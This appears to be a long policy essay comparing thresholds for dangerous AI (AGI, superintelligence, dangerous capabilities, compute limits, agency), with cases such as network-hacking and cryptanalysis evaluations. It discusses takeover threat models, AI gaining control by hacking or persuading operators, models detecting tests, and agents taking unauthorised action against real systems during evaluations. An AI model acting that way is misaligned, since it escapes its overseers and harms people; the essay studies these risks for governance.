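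Aguirre notes in another footnote that increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be especially hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a developer might get an exemption for a model that only answers questions, and a customer might then connect it to software that lets it act. Aguirre suggests limiting such a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. A regulator would also have to keep checking the system after its release, because it might lose the property that qualified it for the exemption.

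### Does a takeover need many abilities?

The third premise is plausible given everything a takeover would involve. An AI system trying to replace human rule would have to evade detection, obtain money and computers, win allies or defeat enemies, and then keep power stations and chip factories running. People would resist throughout, and would probably look for any serious weakness in the system. Ngo stresses that taking over the world is very hard, partly because people in power usually act when they see their position weakening.

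Von Wendt gives a counterexample that closely matches Case C. An AI system with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a global nuclear war, even if it could not recognise images or control a robot. Defenders of the premise can reply that starting a war is different from taking control, because the war would also destroy the power grid the system runs on. The premise then holds, but the conclusion covers only the danger of AI taking control. Destroying a civilisation requires fewer abilities than running one, and human extinction is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone is left in charge.

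The strategist might even be able to take control, because it could persuade chemists and engineers to do the work it could not do itself. Strategy and persuasion each count as one skill on a test, but they are useful in nearly every field, so it is debatable whether Case C is narrow at all. A defender of the AGI concept could say that the strategist is dangerous because its talent is general in its effects. But then "general" no longer refers to the range of tasks a system can perform, and a test of that range would not identify the strategist as dangerous.

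AI systems may also reach a goal without the abilities that people would use. The first programs to beat the best chess players probably had poorer intuition than their opponents, but made up for it by searching far more moves. Go programs that could defeat the world's best players turned out to have a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. The Go example supports both sides, because the programs won without an ability that had seemed essential, but people eventually found the gap. They had many games in which to look for it, and might not have as much time during a takeover.

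### Whether human level is the right threshold

Von Wendt concludes that the line between harmless and dangerous AI must lie somewhere below human-level ability in most fields. In addition to the example of the strategist, he points out that any system whose weakest abilities had reached the human level would already be far superhuman in others, such as memory and speed. By the time it counted as AGI, it might be unstoppable. He also worries that people who associate danger with human-level intelligence will assume they are safe until scientists fully understand the brain.

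The commenter who described the imitator doubted that anyone knows the line is that low. However, the two examples are compatible. The strategist would be dangerous despite lacking human-level generality, while the imitator would be harmless even with it. If both are possible, then no level of generality separates dangerous systems from harmless ones, and lowering the line to include the strategist would also restrict more harmless systems.

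Von Wendt lists seven relevant properties of an AI system, which are breadth of ability, complexity, opaqueness, knowledge of the world, awareness of its own place in the world, a tendency to change over time, and computing power. He deliberately omits internet access because he thinks a system that would be dangerous once connected is already dangerous, just as dynamite is dangerous even when nobody is holding a match to it. Another commenter objects that dynamite is explosive from the start, whereas a learning system acquires dangerous abilities through contact with the world, so access helps to create the hazard.

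"Human level" also covers several events that could happen at different times. AI could greatly speed up AI research, transform the economy or become able to attempt a takeover before it matched people at everything. For example, a system with poor scientific judgement might compensate by trying thousands of research directions at once. An AI's inability to do something is reassuring only if a catastrophe would require that ability. The single threshold also becomes less useful as AI advances. These events may happen years apart, which matters little when all of them are decades away but a great deal when one is imminent.

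Defenders can reply that general ability may be a useful warning sign even if it does not cause the harm, because, as Aguirre observes, progress in one of the abilities that AI lacks usually comes with progress in others. "AGI" is also easier to explain to the public than a list of seven properties. These are good reasons to keep the term for broad warnings, but they do not help an inspector who has to judge a system with uneven abilities.

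### Two opposed rejections

Some critics reject the whole argument because they consider AGI an illusion that distorts governance. They argue that intelligence does not by itself make a machine autonomous, and that no amount of it would give a machine unlimited power. The point about autonomy seems correct, since a language model could probably become much better at answering questions without developing long-term aims. But the takeover argument also applies to AI that people deliberately make autonomous. Aguirre notes that companies are building such agents, and he calls the claim that AI cannot have its own goals "absolute nonsense". To take over, a group of AI systems would need only more power than the people trying to stop them, not unlimited power.

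Luuk, by contrast, takes superintelligence seriously but thinks that governments should concentrate on something else. He divides an agent's real-world impact, which he calls competence, into three parts:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

I is intelligence, K is the relevant knowledge the agent can use, and C is control, meaning the actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. Each is a score from 0 to 1. An agent with no control has no competence, however intelligent it is. An agent with a lot of control can have a large impact even with little intelligence or knowledge. Luuk compares such an agent to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm.

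Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and what they can find out. An operator could give each system only the permissions it needs, require several people to approve critical actions, and keep dangerous knowledge in separate places. In the digital simulation, adding slow authorisation steps to 10 of the 100 hypotheses reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The delays affected the superintelligent agent more because it wasted so little time on bad ideas.

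Much of what the formula is meant to support is already built into it. With full knowledge, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases competence only from 2C to 3C, or by half, while doubling control always doubles competence. Luuk presents the formula as a minimal sketch, but people who fear AGI would object to the idea behind it. It treats the three quantities as separate, when an agent can use its intelligence to gain knowledge and control. The agent might hack a system or persuade its operator. People might also give it control because it is useful. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose rivals let AI make faster and better decisions, and who ends up clicking "yes, go ahead". Ngo similarly doubts that companies in a competitive market would keep AGI on secure hardware with a short list of permitted actions. He thinks it more likely that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant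 on their phone.

Luuk answers some of this by arguing that persuading one employee achieves little if several people must independently approve an action, and that a superintelligence would not necessarily find a flaw in every system before the defenders respond. But he concedes that commercial pressure tends to erode such barriers, and that his approach would fail if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit. The disagreement is mostly about whether institutions could maintain the barriers for long enough, which is an empirical question that the simulation does not address.

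Luuk also argues against limiting intelligence. If an AI system improved itself very fast, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improved slowly, restrictions on control and knowledge would have time to work too. This is a good argument against weakening a system that is already running, but it is less effective against a limit on training, which would prevent anyone from building the system.

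### Moving the line up to superintelligence

Some of the people most worried about AI have stopped using AGI as their main threshold. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose executive director is Aguirre, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built and controlled safely, and until the public strongly supports it. According to the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, leading figures want controllable AI tools for specific problems in areas such as health and energy.

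In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how a ban on building superintelligence could work. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think AGI would also pose significant risks, but they focus on superintelligence because, in their view, people could not recover from building a superintelligent system with the wrong goals.

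Drawing the line higher, at superintelligence, makes the takeover argument stronger. A system that surpassed people at every cognitive task would surpass them at strategy, persuasion and weapons research, so nobody would need to ask whether it could learn them. Comparisons with clever but manageable people would no longer apply either. Aguirre asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times as fast, and compares human control of a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. The imitator would fall below the line as long as it only matched people, and a ban on systems above the line would still allow many useful general systems.

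The definition is still ambiguous about whether a system must outperform any one person or humanity as a whole. A single system that was smarter than any one person but weaker than humanity as a whole might be no more threatening than an exceptionally gifted human. Aguirre's definition requires a system to outperform the collective expertise of humanity, while the one that Scher and colleagues use does not specify which comparison applies.

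A more serious problem is that superintelligence may come too late to serve as a warning. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems able to do AI research could produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years. The agreement they propose would therefore stop progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate the research. AGI, or at least one ability it might have, is still an important threshold even in a plan to prevent superintelligence.

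Scher and colleagues would set the limits by training compute, because governments can track the specialised chips that large training runs need. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as much compute as that limit allows. Aguirre also wants to prevent superintelligence, but he proposes a starting limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. The proposals can differ this much because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, which is also why Scher and colleagues chose a low limit.

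Raising the threshold also excludes more of the systems that might be dangerous without being general. The strategist would not count as a superintelligence if it could not follow an undergraduate chemistry course, even if it could outwit governments. A compute limit might still cover it if its training were large enough. The biological design model could fall below even that limit. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold needed about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor training.

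## Dangerous capabilities and the thresholds built on them

The biological design model of Case A is too narrow to be AGI, and its training might be too small for a compute limit to cover it, but it could still help someone design a new pathogen. Many developers and governments therefore look for specific abilities as well as general intelligence. A dangerous capability is a specific ability that could cause mass harm if someone used it. The usual examples are hacking and work on biological or chemical weapons. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also include deception and a system's ability to copy itself onto new machines, and stress that their list is incomplete.

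### One ability may be enough

The main argument for this concept starts from the uneven abilities of AI systems. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI continues to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, the first threats to whole societies would probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. An expert who wanted to build a biological weapon would need a model that was very good at biology, but the model wouldn't need to be able to draft a contract or count the objects in a photograph.

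The argument works best for misuse, because the user can supply whatever the system lacks. The expert already has a goal, a laboratory, money and the patience to repeat failed experiments, so the model only has to provide the missing science. An AI system that tried to take control from humanity would have no such partner unless it could recruit one. Transformer concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly find that the AI would need a range of advanced abilities.

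Misuse may also fall short of an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented cyberattacks or biological attacks by people using AI as a tool. An engineered pandemic is the most plausible exception, though nobody knows how likely one would be to kill everyone. On this view, a list of dangerous capabilities mostly identifies systems that could kill thousands or millions of people. That is a good reason to have the list, but not every system it identifies is an existential danger.

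### Abilities and the defences they meet

The researcher Kaj Sotala uses the term "crucial capability" for an ability that, at a high enough level, would by itself let an AI system do enormous damage. The level required depends on the defences the system would face. Skill at biological warfare that could overwhelm a country with no disease surveillance might do much less damage to one that detected outbreaks within days and could produce a vaccine within weeks. The level required also depends on how much damage counts as dangerous, since killing a thousand people takes less skill than killing a billion.

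One might simply assume that no defence would stop a superintelligent system. For weaker systems, somebody has to compare their abilities with the defences against them. Sometimes ordinary human intelligence is enough to be dangerous. A person with the authority to launch a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war, and so could an AI system given the same authority.

This account gives governments options besides restricting AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Such measures would help whether the attacker was a terrorist, a state or an AI system acting by itself. However, the account makes thresholds harder to set. An inspector would have to assess both the model and the world's defences, and a threshold that was sensible one year might be too strict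 or too lax the next.

### Breaking into networks

The strongest evidence of a dangerous capability concerns hacking. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute, a British government body, had earlier built an easier network called The Last Ones. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network's 32 steps. It was weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route for the attacker to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

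Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. It represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive research, and it took five months to build. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
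| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

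Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the tests. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for an intruder, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The results therefore do not show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. The institute still treats the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

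Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware. It reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

### Finding flaws in cryptography

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project,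 such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies of the model worked out the key idea by exchanging messages.

Cryptographers express the number of steps an attack needs as a power of two. For the smallest version of HAWK, the new attack reduced that number from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *Beyond LWE* (2026) estimates reductions from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the larger versions. Those attacks are still impractical, since a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about ten million years to complete 2¹⁰⁸. But HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of its keys to restore the original security, which would have removed much of its appeal, and they withdrew it.

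The attack harmed nobody, because HAWK was only a candidate and no product relied on it. An equally severe flaw in a scheme that protected bank transfers would have been an emergency, even though the ability involved would have been the same.

The HAWK result is also better than what these models usually achieve. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) compares five general-purpose models on a large collection of encryption schemes, many of them in weakened versions. The best model, Mythos 5, broke 61 schemes in at least one version, and the worst broke 24. Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of those had a flaw in the design. For most of the others, the models exploited mistakes in the code or the written specification. An attacker could exploit such mistakes too, so the distinction matters more to cryptographers than to the people whose data is at risk.

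### Designing organisms

Biology has the best real examples of systems that resemble Case A. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a specialised biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time AI had designed a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Some other models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than the natural versions. However, many AI-generated designs do not work, so somebody still has to make and test them in a laboratory.

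*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Researchers studied 57 of the most advanced more closely and put 13 in the highest category of concern, "Red", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Of those 13, 8 were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues cite a different survey, which found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

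These figures are weaker evidence of danger than the hacking tests. The AI Security Institute could watch a model carry out a complete attack, whereas nobody can lawfully or safely check whether a biological tool would help someone start a pandemic. Researchers instead set harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle that is. The evidence shows that narrow tools can contribute something important to a biological attack, but not that their contribution would be enough to make one possible.

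### Do dangerous skills come from generality?

The hacking and cryptography results both came from general-purpose models, so defenders of the AGI concept can argue with good reason that, in practice, dangerous skills appear as by-products of general progress. Breaking into Zero Energy took programming, planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, all useful in ordinary office work. Anthropic connects its cryptography results to the research-level mathematics that language models had already done. Developers may find it very hard to build a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

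The results also do not fit Transformer's prediction of systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Astra is so broadly capable that OpenAI thought it probably marked the onset of AGI. Someone who agrees could count Astra's hacking as evidence that AGI is the right threshold.

But generality does not separate the models that passed from the ones that failed. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general-purpose model, and it never solved Zero Energy. An inspector who knew only that all three OpenAI models were general could not have predicted which would pass. Anthropic's model had also completed the institute's earlier network in April, five months before OpenAI announced an "AGI era". Greater general ability probably makes dangerous skills more likely, so a forecaster has reason to follow it, but an inspector still has to test for the skills themselves.

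Biology fits the reply less well. *ADAPT*, a programme for detecting pathogens made with AI's help, distinguishes language models, which spread existing biological knowledge to more people, from specialised models, which extend what anyone can design. Developers increasingly combine the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents can already choose and operate some specialised tools, so users may need less expertise. The forum, an industry group, also warns that such agents may come to imitate tools with restricted access, or help users restore abilities that a tool's makers removed.

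The danger may therefore lie in combining a specialised tool that can design an organism with a general agent that can use the tool. A test of either one alone could miss this danger. This is equally a problem for people who look only for AGI and for those who test each model separately for dangerous skills.

### The developers' thresholds

A capability threshold is a developer's commitment to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks containing such commitments in 2025.

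OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" capability if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The higher level is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two alternative conditions for reaching it in cybersecurity:

- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them.
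- Given only a high-level goal, the model can plan and carry out a complete and novel attack on a well-protected target.

The Zero Energy results support the second condition, although the models' unintended head start weakens that support. They are less relevant to the first, because the network was invented. Both conditions refer to well-protected systems, so they measure ability against the defences of the time, as Sotala's concept does. If companies improved their security enough, the same model might no longer count as Critical.

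On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for Critical capability. As a precaution, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. Thesis9 reports that by November OpenAI had concluded that both GPT-6.2 models met the threshold.

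Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken precautions on similarly incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels depended partly on a model's knowledge and abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released at Level 3. Tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels in several domains. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was its first model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added safeguards.

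All three companies thus treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, which makes sense when missing a dangerous system is worse than wrongly restricting a safe one. But each company wrote its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had reached it. Outside tests, such as those on Zero Energy, are useful partly because OpenAI did not judge the results itself.

### Training compute as a stand-in

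European law combines the two concepts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act treats a model as "general-purpose" only if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The law then presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold might never apply to a model skilled only in biology, whatever organisms it could design. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are foundation models (models that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

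Bengio and colleagues count a few biological models as general-purpose AI because they can do many different tasks within biology. A regulator could read the European definition the same way, but the compute threshold would still be an obstacle. Training AlphaFold took less than a thousandth of the European threshold and less than a ten-thousandth of the Californian one.

Compute works better as a stand-in for the broad skills of large language models, because those skills have grown with the scale of training. But the relation between compute and skills keeps changing. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations today. That run would be well below the current European threshold, even though the threshold was meant to cover models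 of that kind.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, deals with this problem by letting the parties revise the limits and by restricting research into more efficient training methods. To make evasion harder, it would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than about 16 of the most advanced AI chips together outside a monitored facility. These severe restrictions show how much a government would have to control if it relied on compute to keep ability below a fixed level. However, the treaty was designed to prevent superintelligence, not to catch every model that is good at hacking, and the two Astra models suggest that dangerous hacking ability can come before superintelligence.

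### Defining danger by the harm

SB 53 also defines danger partly by its consequences, since a "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the law counts such an incident only if a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A definition based on harm alone would also cover abilities that legislators didn't foresee. California's list gives up some of that coverage so that developers know what to look for.

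Rules based on harm also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison of the Californian and European rules on incidents, which found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. If criminals used one model in a hundred attacks on hospitals and each attack killed ten people, a thousand people would die without any single attack reaching 50 deaths. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses and no way to give a case higher priority because the harm would be irreversible. This last gap matters for the present question because irreversibility distinguishes an existential catastrophe from other disasters.

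To apply such a definition in advance, somebody has to estimate how likely the harm is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) finds no agreement on how to do this. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods without specifying any. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem and largely solved it. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, assigned a probability to each and combined them into an overall estimate. The method requires engineers to know in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, and nobody has a comparable list of failures for general-purpose AI.

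### One system at a time

None of the thresholds described here measures what happens when several AI systems interact. OpenAI's conditions for cybersecurity concern what a model can do, the European and Californian compute levels apply to individual models, and the proposed treaty counts the operations in a training run. California's definition of harm comes closest, because it can include damage that a model does together with other software, if the model contributed materially. Bengio and colleagues note that tests for biological and chemical risk generally assess tools one by one, although a real project might use several. They consider it unclear whether the results overstate or understate the danger. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess a whole system, including its tools and interfaces. Such an assessment would cover a biological model connected to an agent if both belonged to one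 product, but not if a user connected two separate products.

Of the five cases, the concept of dangerous capability works most clearly for the biological design model, which a test for dangerous biology would catch. Whether it also identifies the strategist depends on which capabilities are listed as dangerous. Researchers often include persuasion, but the areas that OpenAI named in August 2026 were biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Tests limited to those four areas could miss a system that was poor at all of them but superhuman at persuasion.

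The imitator might reach a threshold for helping beginners, since it could coach a novice as well as a skilled virologist could, but it would not reach one that required superhuman skill. Each of the thousand agents in Case D would test below the thresholds because each is only moderately able, and testing one agent would not reveal what the group could do. In the economy of Case E, every service might test below every threshold for as long as the economy lasted.

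### How much help is "meaningful uplift"?

Discussions of biological weapons often use the phrase "meaningful uplift", which means that a model would noticeably improve someone's chance of success compared with using the internet alone. The phrase sets no numerical threshold. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a weapon and that a model doubles each group's chance of success. If the chance rises from one in a million to two in a million, the expected number of successes rises from 0.00002 a year to 0.00004. If it rises from 10% to 20%, the expected number rises from two a year to four, which would be a global emergency.

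To tell the two apart, a developer would need to know how many people are trying and how likely they are to succeed without help. Neither figure is public, and perhaps nobody knows them. Uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who do not, measure only how much the model helps. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks. The earlier studies had few participants and were soon out of date because AI had improved. Other tests measure knowledge instead. OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, but answering questions about an experiment is easier than performing it.

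Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of quantifying risk. One is to estimate the probability and damage of specific scenarios. The other is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. An attack that needs a working design, a supply of material and a way to spread the result would have at least three such steps, and new test results could change the estimate for any of them. Both methods rely heavily on guesses from experts, who find it difficult to give well-calibrated ones.

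A threshold without numbers can still be useful if the developer takes precautions whenever there is serious doubt. But two companies could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions about whether its help was "meaningful", and both follow their own rules. A company under pressure to release a product would have an incentive to choose the interpretation that permits the release.

### Dangers missing from the list

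A list of dangerous abilities includes only those its writers could imagine, and what people can imagine can change quickly, as it has in cryptography. In about a year, according to Anthropic, language models went from being unable to break the simplest ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. OpenAI's Critical conditions refer to exploiting flaws in systems and to carrying out attacks. A model that found a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher, but never attacked anything, might meet neither condition, even though its discovery could expose the data of billions of people.

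Some harmful traits do not look like dangerous abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and agreeable, and Transformer suggests that this may have played a significant part in several suicides. A tester looking for weapons knowledge would have had no reason to measure flattery. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category, such as those that arise when AI systems interact in unexpected ways.

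The AGI concept has an advantage here, because a rule that restricts every sufficiently general system also covers those whose dangers nobody has foreseen. Such a rule would also restrict many harmless systems. A regulator could reasonably test for specific known dangers and treat some measure of general ability as a reason to look for unknown ones. The European definition already works somewhat like this, although it leaves out narrow systems.

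Testing for more dangerous capabilities also takes time, may miss some of them, and can itself do damage. Anthropic's model needed about a week to find its improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but two researchers took almost a month to satisfy themselves that the attack was correct. Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can now detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could escape notice. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute and two developers described agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute had recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

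### Who uses the ability, and why

A test of ability does not show who will use a system or for what purpose. The skill that broke HAWK is just as useful to people who design encryption, and Anthropic expects them to use it to strengthen future standards. A company could also have a model attack the company's network, then fix the weaknesses the model exploited. If the system is an agent, its own goals matter too, and a test of its hacking skill would not show what they are.

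OpenAI has responded by giving users different levels of access. Thesis9 reports that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity work, while approved security specialists can use a more permissive version, which the company still monitors. Under this arrangement, the company uses the capability threshold to decide when such controls are necessary and considers the user's identity and purpose separately. Separating these decisions is sensible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers.

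Governments outside the United States and China have mostly regulated conduct. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concerned what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Rules on conduct spare harmless users, but officials can usually enforce them only after someone has broken them. That is tolerable for fraud, where courts can compensate the victims, but much less so for a pandemic. The users of an open model are also difficult to control, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The developers of the eight fully open biological tools in the "Red" category, for example, can no longer choose who uses them.

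## Agency, planning and strategic awareness

Tests of ability do not reveal a system's own goals, so some researchers look at its agency when judging danger, meaning whether it pursues goals, plans how to reach them and understands how power would help. On this view, a system poses a danger of takeover only if it has the ability to take over and would use that ability against people's wishes.

### Three conditions for a takeover

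Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

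The first condition is weaker than AGI, because a system can meet it with a few such tasks. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

His example of the second condition is the kind of thinking a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A system can meet the condition without a permanent goal, and even if it can only answer questions. A thermostat does not meet it, because it has no model of the world that it could use to compare courses of action. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not meet it either, unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own.

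A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. The Go program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it models only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness.

The three conditions form the first premise of a six-premise argument, in which each premise assumes the ones before it:

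1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
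5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021, Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. This implies a joint probability of about 8% for the other five premises if the first is true. Someone can therefore expect powerful AI agents soon and still think a takeover is unlikely. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

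The second premise was open to doubt when he wrote. Many tasks, such as translation, do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and specialised systems may be more efficient. But planning is useful, and training a system that plans may be the easiest way to get a capable one. Companies have since settled part of the question by building agents for long software projects.

Agency matters so much in this argument because a planning system could resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not respond to cleanup efforts by evading them. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain such a system in time. Systems that do seek power would work against their operators. He expects many AI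 systems to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, a claim called instrumental convergence.

This reasoning is convincing for harm that builds up gradually, but less so for an engineered virus, which could keep spreading after people switched off the system that designed it.

### Rating real systems

Real systems have these properties to different degrees. Matteucci and colleagues group planning, strategic awareness and related traits into a cluster they call "Property X", and argue that danger comes from combining it with high capability. They compare AI to power generation, where climate harm depends on how much energy the world generates and how much carbon that releases. People could generate less energy, switch to cleaner sources or capture the carbon. The equivalents for AI are to limit capability, build systems low in Property X, or find a reliable way to make AI systems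 pursue the goals people intend.

They favour directing research towards systems low in Property X, partly to gain time for the last of these. They think such systems could still provide most of the benefits people want from AI, including new medicines and fusion power. The losses would be greatest in areas that benefit from long-term planning and very high autonomy, such as military operations and autonomous scientific discovery.

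Nobody has a direct test for Property X, so Matteucci and colleagues used their own judgement to rate some well-known systems. AlphaFold and Tesla's self-driving software got "none/low" and ChatGPT "low/medium". CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, got "medium" because its planning was limited to one domain. GATO, a DeepMind system that could do many kinds of task, got "high". The researchers predict, but do not show, that other experts would give similar ratings.

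A more detailed scheme comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, who rate agents from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how strongly an agent affects its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is the ability to divide a difficult goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks. They give four examples:

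| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The self-driving car has the highest total score across the four scales, although nobody expects it to seize power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up the scores, and the example shows why a total would be a poor measure of takeover risk. None of the scales measures strategic awareness, which Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack.

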